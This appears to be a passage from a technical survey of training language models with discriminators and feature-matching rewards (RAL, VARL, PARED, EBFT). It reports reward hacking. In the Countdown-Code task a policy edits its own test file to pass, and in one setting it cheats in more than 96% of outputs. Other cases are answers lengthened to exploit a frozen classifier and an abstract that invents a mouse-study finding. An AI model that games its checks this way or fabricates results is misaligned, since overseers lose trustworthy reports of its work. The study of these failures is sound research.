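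A discriminator trained to tell demonstrations from the model's own outputs can succeed by recognising the model's style. One method prevents this by counting the model's reasoning as positive, along with the demonstrations, if it reaches the same final answer. The negatives are model reasoning that reaches a different answer and copies of demonstrations with errors inserted, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Both groups then contain text from both sources, so the model's style doesn't reveal which group an example belongs to.

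On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 31% when every demonstration was labelled positive and every model output negative. Labelling by agreement on the answer instead raised this to 56%. With the inserted errors as well, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

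The main experiments tested three larger models on GSM8K and on two datasets with reasoning written by language models, one medical, with quality checks by doctors, and one covering many subjects. The best version of R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine cases. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8% with R-AIRL and 70.1% with SFT. But each R-AIRL result was the best of three versions, and simply rewarding correct answers did better in all nine cases.

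Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as needing no external verifier, but in these tasks, comparing final answers with the demonstrated ones largely serves as one. The method would be harder to apply to letters or stories, where agreement with a demonstration has no clear meaning.

### A judge that sees only the final answer

Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), by Bou and colleagues, is closer to the basic discriminator. A separate language model, the judge, reads a prompt and a final answer and labels the answer A (demonstration) or B (generated). The policy's only reward is the probability of A, or zero if the answer is badly formatted. The judge doesn't reason before answering. It also isn't shown the policy's reasoning, so the demonstrations don't need to include any.

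They first tested RAL on three tasks for which an exact check exists, but used the check only to measure the results:

- **Multiplication.** The model multiplies two four-digit numbers. A program computed the 20,000 demonstrated answers.
- **Countdown-Code.** The model gets three or four numbers and a target, and has to write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. It puts the expression in one Python file, while a second file contains the test. Since it can edit both files, it can also cheat by changing the test. GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstrations, and a program removed any that were wrong.
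- **Chemistry.** The model reads a molecule's structure in SMILES, a notation that describes molecules as strings of characters, and gives the molecular formula. An existing dataset supplied the correct formulas.

All policies and judges were Qwen3 models. Judge sizes are in brackets, in billions of parameters.

| Task and policy size | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Exact check | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
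| Multiplication, 0.6B | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% | 0.5% |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7B | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 | 44.9 |
| Chemistry, 8B | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% | 94.5% |

The Countdown-Code row shows average reward out of 100, and a readable but wrong solution earned 20 points. If every output was readable, an average of 87.8 means that the model solved about 85% of the puzzles. Bou and colleagues rarely saw the model edit the test.

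Contrasting demonstrations with the model's own outputs can produce a reward that favors correct answers. Suppose a question has one correct answer and the model finds it a fraction $a$ of the time. The demonstrations always contain that answer, so a perfect discriminator gives it a score of $1/(1+a)$, which is at least 0.5, and gives every wrong answer 0. When the answers are bare numbers, they have no differences in style, so the discriminator can only tell the two sources apart by whether the answer is correct.

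This also explains why larger judges did better. On Countdown-Code, smaller judges stopped improving the policy or made it worse, while the 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the exact check. An imperfect judge may also give useful partial credit. In multiplication and Countdown-Code, wrong answers tended to score higher when they were numerically closer to the target. An exact check gives the policy nothing to learn from when all the samples for a question are wrong, which often happened at the start of the chemistry runs.

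### Does the judge match an exact check?

Bou and colleagues conclude that RAL can match or exceed training on exact checks. RAL's leads of 1.1 points on multiplication and 2.0 points on Countdown-Code are within the margins of error, so "match" is the better description. They also trained RAL for longer than the exact-check baselines. On multiplication, the larger judges were slightly behind the baseline at 2,000 steps and caught up by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, the largest judge needed 4,000 steps to move ahead. The results show that training with a judge can reach the same level as training on exact checks, but not that it is as efficient.

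The reported scores are also the best that each run achieved on the held-out questions, which favours runs with more evaluations. If accuracy on multiplication had levelled off at around 94%, the best of 12 independent evaluations on 800 questions would overstate it by about 1.3 points. The baseline scores were picked the same way from fewer evaluations, so the extra benefit to RAL is probably a fraction of a point. That could matter for multiplication but not for chemistry, where the lead was 13.7 points and RAL with the largest judge also improved faster than the exact check.

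The judges also had sources of information other than the demonstrations. The Countdown-Code judge's prompt included the rules for a valid solution and whether the model had changed the test. The multiplication prompt described the demonstrations as exact products. The largest Countdown-Code judge was also about 19 times the size of the policy and may already have been good at arithmetic. A frozen judge of the same size would have helped show how much the demonstrations contributed, but Bou and colleagues tested one only on the biomedical abstracts.

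The SFT results were mixed. The SFT models answered without reasoning, which is a severe handicap when multiplying four-digit numbers, but they scored 94.5% on chemistry, well above both RAL and the exact check. If a model can learn to produce the demonstrated answers directly, a discriminator may add computation without improving the result.

Damani and colleagues had less success with a discriminator as the only reward. On program bugs with human-written fixes, their model learned to make small changes as people do but didn't fix more bugs. On Countdown-Code, with demonstrations by OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy hardly improved. However, their discriminator was no larger than the policy, and one pass through the Countdown-Code data took only about 117 updates. Bou and colleagues needed a large judge and thousands of steps, so the two results are compatible.

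### Keeping the two models in balance

If the discriminator learns too quickly, it scores every policy output near zero, and the rewards don't distinguish better outputs from worse ones. But if it learns too slowly, the policy exploits its mistakes. Bou et al. and Damani et al. therefore skip discriminator updates when the discriminator's accuracy is above a threshold, although Bou et al. limit the number of consecutive skips.

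A discriminator can also forget how to detect a trick after the policy moves on to another, so the first trick may work again. A replay buffer reduces this by mixing old outputs into the discriminator's training data. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic labelled everything a tie. DeepMath accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. Even with the buffer, rewards oscillated in the poetry runs.

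Scoring more tokens can make training less stable. In Fanconi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% on GSM8K with one score at the end of the output and 38.4% with a score at every token. More frequent scores could in principle show which step went wrong, but the discriminator's errors at individual tokens made the rewards noisier.

### Looking human is not being correct

In the hardest test by Bou and colleagues, the policy had to write an abstract for a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the proposal's title. The demonstrations were about 20,000 real abstracts. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge had 235 billion. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. The table shows how often they chose wrongly; 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

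| Writer | Biomedical experts | Five AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same model before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The improvement with the AI judges is large. The experts' 55% has a margin of error of 9 points, so the gain over the original model is less certain there. The policy's performance also dropped and recovered several times during training.

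But the evaluators judged only whether an abstract looked real. One generated abstract reported that a treatment for kidney injury had outperformed a leading drug candidate in preliminary studies in mice. The model had seen only the title, so it had invented the finding. All five AI judges and most of the experts mistook the abstract for the real one. Real proposals often report preliminary results, so a good discriminator would give a lower score to an honest abstract without any. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

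The formula for the best discriminator has the same weakness. If 30% of people repeat a myth and the model does so 5% of the time, the myth scores 0.30/0.35 = 0.86, and training pushes the model to repeat it more often. A correct solution that no person would write scores 0. In multiplication, an answer looks like a demonstration exactly when it is correct, but the two can differ whenever people make mistakes or a question has many good answers.

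A discriminator can also rely on features that have little to do with quality. When Damani and colleagues trained one on whole stories, it relied heavily on story length, and the length of the model's stories varied widely during training. One remedy is to show the discriminator only the properties that the model is supposed to copy.

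## Does it help to compare outputs only in chosen properties?

One can control which differences a discriminator can use by comparing outputs only in a few chosen properties, called features. For a story, these might be tone, genre and length. A feature map is a function $\phi$ that turns an output $y$ into its features $z=\phi(y)$.

The probability of a combination of features is the total probability of all the outputs that have it:

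$$p_{\text{human}}(z\mid x)=\sum_{y:\,\phi(y)=z}p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)$$

Comparing only chosen properties makes coverage much easier. Five tones, eight genres and ten ranges of length give 400 combinations, so 100,000 demonstrations average 250 per combination. This pools demonstrations across prompts, which is reasonable if good stories have similar features whatever the prompt. The coverage coefficient is never larger for features than for outputs, because a ratio of two sums can't exceed the largest ratio between their terms. For example, a policy that writes a paraphrase nobody has written has an infinite coefficient over outputs, but the paraphrase may have ordinary features.

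Features also help with answers that people can word in many ways. In the earlier example, "I don't know" was more probable than any single wording of the helpful advice. If a feature records whether an answer gives advice, the comparison is 60% for advice against 5% for "I don't know".

Comparing outputs only in chosen properties is an older idea than language models. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Two policies with the same average features then earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the expert's average features can therefore do about as well as the expert without learning the expert's reward. According to course slides from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, not with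 the number of possible states.

### What the features leave out

Suppose we compare answers only by their length, tone and topic. "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C" and "At sea level, water boils at 150 °C" match on all three, so every reward based on those features gives them the same score. With a KL penalty, the best policy produces the two sentences in the same proportion as the reference model. If the reference model produces the false sentence rather than the true one three times in ten, the best policy does too.

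An omitted property can also get worse if neglecting it makes a rewarded feature easier to improve. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) considers an agent that can shift resources between properties and whose reward always rises with the properties it includes. The paper proves that if optimisation converges, the omitted properties end up at their minimum. Matching demonstrations should be less dangerous, because the reward for a feature stops rising once the model's outputs have as much of it as the demonstrations do.

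*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to omitted features, using data from 97 people who did short psychology tasks, such as choosing ten times between four decks of cards with different risks. The researchers trained some language models to predict each human choice, as in SFT. For others, they added a penalty whenever a feature of the model's behaviour, such as how often it stayed with a winning deck, differed from the human average. The table shows how often a classifier classified the models' behaviour as human.

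| Training | Features matched in training | Other features, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices only | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Human choices and features | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Feature matching added 24 points on the features it used, but only 5 on other features of the same task and 3 on different tasks. So it made the rest of the models' behaviour only slightly more human. The models were choosing cards and tiles, and the effect could be different for text.

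### Multiplying a correctness check by human-likeness

If a program can check whether an output is correct, the features don't need to capture correctness. Damani and colleagues combine such a check with a discriminator in a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). The reward is

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y\text{ passes the check}]\times D(\phi(y),x)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's score for the output's features. A wrong output earns nothing, however human it looks, and a correct one earns more if it resembles the demonstrations. The average reward is the share of outputs that pass, multiplied by the average discriminator score of those that pass. If 60% pass with an average score of 0.4, the average reward is 0.24.

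Multiplying also reduces the range of outputs the discriminator has to cover. Its score affects the reward only for outputs that pass the check, so Damani and colleagues train it only on those. The score must not be negative, though, or a correct output could get a lower reward than a wrong one. This is one reason to use $D$ itself rather than its log-odds, which can be negative.

They tested VARL on three tasks.

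| Task | Demonstrations | What the discriminator receives | Measure | Before | VARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 22,000 fixes by people | The problem and both versions of the program | Accuracy | 50% | 65% |
| Stories | 25,000 Reddit stories by people | A summary of the story | Wins against human stories | 2% | 22% |
| Countdown-Code | 15,000 answers by OpenAI's o4-mini | The two files the model returns | True accuracy | 20% | 60% |

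In the bug-fixing task, the check was a set of unit tests. Training on the tests alone gave about the same accuracy as VARL, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs, even though its prompt included an instruction not to. With VARL, its edits were about as small as people's.

Training on the discriminator alone made the model's edits small but did not lead it to fix more bugs. The size of an edit is visible in the text, but judging whether a fix works requires running the program or reasoning carefully about it. A perfect discriminator would detect broken fixes, since the human fixes all work. This one was a classifier that labeled fixes without reasoning, and it evidently did not learn to detect broken ones.

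No program can check whether a story is good, so the check for stories was whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, preferred the generated story to the human one. GPT-5.5 made the final comparisons, and VARL's stories still lost nearly four out of five. Stories from training on Flash-Lite's preference alone won slightly more often, but more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, which was rare with every other method.

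GPT-5.5 labelled 15 such properties, and VARL's stories were much closer to human ones in them. But the summaries given to the discriminator also described tone, style and originality, so this test partly measured what the training had matched. Stories were also the only task in which the feature map left out much of the output, since in the other two it removed only the model's reasoning. The discriminator mentioned earlier, which read whole stories and relied on their length, also led to a lower reward from the judge.

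### A checker that the model can fool

In Countdown-Code, the check is flawed because the model can edit the file that contains the test. After SFT followed by training on this check alone, the model cheated in more than 96% of its outputs, compared with about 1% with VARL.

Multiplying the two rewards lets honest attempts earn more than cheating at a lower success rate than adding them does. Suppose the check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the discriminator gives 0.6 to honest answers and 0.1 to answers with an altered test. Cheating always passes the check, so it earns 0.1 when the rewards are multiplied. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns $0.6s$ on average, which is more than cheating once $s$ is above about 17%. If the rewards are added, cheating earns 1.1 and an honest attempt earns $s+0.6$ on average, so $s$ must be above 50%. The model solved about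 20% of the puzzles before this training, which is above the first threshold but below the second. In the experiment, adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixing, but not for Countdown-Code.

Cheating rose briefly at around step 30 of VARL training and then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise altered tests as the model's work once they became common. But 10% of the o4-mini demonstrations also contain cheating, so a perfect discriminator would have pushed the model to cheat in about 10% of passing outputs. The observed rate of 1% is better than the theory predicts, so it may not be reliable.

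A KL penalty towards the SFT model did not prevent cheating. Damani and colleagues explain that a penalty on individual tokens can miss a change in the output as a whole, because a cheating answer reuses many of the SFT model's tokens. But even their strongest penalty, $\beta=0.01$, was weak. For a reward between 0 and 1, it lets the best policy make an output up to $e^{100}$ times as likely as it was under the SFT model. A stronger penalty might have prevented the cheating, though even this one reduced the gain in win rate in the story task.

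### Eight features and no checker

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses far fewer features and no correctness check. Its method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), describes an answer with eight numbers. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness by Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Five describe the mix of topics, and the last is the answer's length. Although the title mentions humans, the main demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children.

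The discriminator is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers:

$$D(z)=\sigma\big(w\cdot P_2(z)+b\big)$$

$P_2(z)$ lists the eight features, their squares and their 28 pairwise products, so $w$ has 44 weights, which anyone can read. The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability, and the reward is $\log D$. The squares let the classifier detect more than a difference in averages. If half of the demonstrations have 100 tokens and half have 300, a model that always writes 200 has the right average length, but its average squared length is 40,000, compared with 50,000 for the demonstrations.

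Wiliński and colleagues first trained the classifier to separate the demonstrations, which GPT-5.1 wrote, from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it scores a random demonstration above a random GPT-OSS-20B answer, which would be 0.5 for guessing. On unseen prompts, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children.

They then used the same score to pick the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each chosen answer against a random one of the other 15. The chosen answer won 383 times, lost 275 times and tied 142 times, so it won only 58.2% of the comparisons that had a winner.

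Separating two writers is a different task from ranking one writer's work, so the gap is less strange than it looks. Suppose nearly all of GPT-5.1's answers have about 600 tokens and nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's have about 400. Length then separates the two models almost perfectly, but it doesn't help pick the best of sixteen 400-token answers. A classifier that separates people from a model can have the same problem if it relies on properties that hardly vary among the model's outputs.

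A control experiment supports this explanation. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without, the AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 for the original task with both audiences pooled. So much of the original separation probably reflected which model had written the answer. Wiliński and colleagues also found that the 16 candidates were often similar, so there were few differences to choose by.

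### Training on the eight-feature reward

PARED did better as a reward for training. Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the classifier to the policy's recent answers during that training. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each trained model's answers to the answers the same model gave before any of this training, excluding ties.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
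| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then maximising the two ratings | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

For Qwen, adding PARED improved on SFT alone by nearly seven points, using the same demonstrations. A simpler method, which trained the SFT model to prefer the demonstrations to saved model answers, reached 82.0%, so some of the gain may come from contrasting demonstrations with model answers, whatever the method. With only 500 demonstrations, SFT reached 57.9%, and adding PARED raised this to 65.5%.

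This reward comes partly from the demonstrations and partly from outside judgement, in the form of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. Simply maximising the ratings made Qwen worse than it was after SFT, which suggests that the demonstrations helped by showing how much of each feature to aim for. But for Gemma, maximising the ratings beat PARED by 14 points.

It is also unclear whether PARED worked by making the answers more like the demonstrations. When training started from the original Qwen model, the distance between its features and those of the demonstrations fell by about 69%. Starting from the SFT model gave the best win rate, but the distance was small at first and then tripled, so something other than closer matching must explain that improvement.

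### Longer answers for a higher reward

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the training from Qwen's SFT model with a frozen classifier. The policy soon found that longer answers earned more.

| | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at the start | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average length at the end | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
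| Wins against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. The frozen classifier was meant to score demonstrations above the policy's answers, but by the end it scored a random demonstration above a random policy answer only about 8% of the time.

This happened because length and its square both had positive weights. For the adult audience, these two terms alone multiply the classifier's odds that an answer is a demonstration by more than ten when its length goes from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The evidence for these weights was probably weak, because at the start of the refitted run the classifier could barely tell the SFT model's answers from the demonstrations (AUC 0.52). A small feature space is easier to cover, but the policy can still move to a part of it where the classifier had few examples.

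Refitting the classifier with the policy's recent answers included corrected this, because it no longer treated extreme length as a sign of a demonstration. Removing length from the features worked about as well, and the SFT model then reached 83.7% with a frozen classifier and 84.6% with a refitted one. A frozen reward does not always fail in this way. When training started from the original Qwen model and used all eight features, the frozen classifier did not cause the same growth in length.

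Readable weights made the fault easy to find, but someone still had to inspect them. Removing length also works only if length does not matter for its own sake. Otherwise, the reward will not penalize answers for being far too short or too long.

### Matching a network's internal features

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), from Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, doesn't require anyone to name the features. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the prompt and an output, and the features are the numbers inside the network a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers. Training makes the following loss small:

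$$L_{\text{FM}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{human}}}\big[\phi(x,y)\big]\Big\|^2$$

For each prompt, this is the squared distance between the average features of the model's outputs and those of the demonstrator's outputs. Most prompts have only one demonstration, $y^*$, so the demonstrator's average is unknown. Using the features of $y^*$ in its place increases the loss by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient on average. The reward for a sampled output is then

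$$r(x,y)=2\,\phi(x,y)\cdot\phi(x,y^*)\;-\;2\,\phi(x,y)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\phi(x,y')\big]$$

An output's reward is higher when its features resemble those of the demonstration, and lower when they resemble those of the model's other outputs. In the example about the colour of the sky, suppose each ending is its own feature. The average reward for an ending is then twice the difference between its human probability and its model probability. If the model always writes "blue", the reward for "blue" is 2 × (0.60 − 1) = −0.8, and the reward for "grey" is 2 × (0.25 − 0) = +0.5. Subtracting the similarity to the model's other outputs therefore discourages collapse without a separate discriminator.

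Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with SFT on three sets of demonstrations, only one of which came from people. For programming questions, they used solutions written by another language model, as Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues describe in *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025). They also used code without questions, which *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports that language models had rewritten. For translation, they used sentence pairs curated by people.

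Where possible, they also trained on an automatic check. For programming questions, they checked whether the code passed its unit tests. For translation, they used BLEU, which measures word overlap rather than correctness. The coding model was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the translation model was Llama-3.2-1B. COMET is an automatic score of translation quality. The last two rows give the SFT loss on unseen demonstrations.

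| Measure | Before | SFT | EBFT | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after programming questions | 48.4% | 48.3% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy after plain code | 47.3% | 50.4% | 54.8% | – |
| Translation quality (COMET) | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| SFT loss, programming questions (lower is better) | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.774 |
| SFT loss, translation (lower is better) | 1.870 | 1.782 | 1.670 | 2.454 |

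On code, EBFT was about as accurate as training on unit tests and clearly better than SFT. Its lead was much smaller in translation, the only task with human data. Starting from an SFT model raised the score of training on BLEU to 0.724, but EBFT reached 0.734 from the same start.

Surprisingly, EBFT achieved a lower SFT loss than SFT itself. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the EBFT loss approximates the SFT loss when the model is already close to the data and the features are rescaled so that a few don't dominate. This explains why the two objectives agree, but not why EBFT did better than training on the SFT loss directly. Like other on-policy methods, EBFT takes more computation per update than SFT.

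To limit that drawback, the model writes only eight tokens at a time, starting from many different points in a demonstration, so most of the text before those tokens still comes from the demonstration, as in SFT. The features of longer outputs also became closer to those of the demonstrations, but the experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters.

We can't tell what EBFT's features leave out by inspecting them, as we can with PARED's eight. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that EBFT has so many features that matching their averages may come close to matching the whole distribution. However, replacing the feature network's weights with random numbers reduced performance only modestly, and using a larger feature network made little difference. The gains may therefore depend less on capturing the meaning of the text than on comparing the model's own samples with demonstrations in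 many ways at once.
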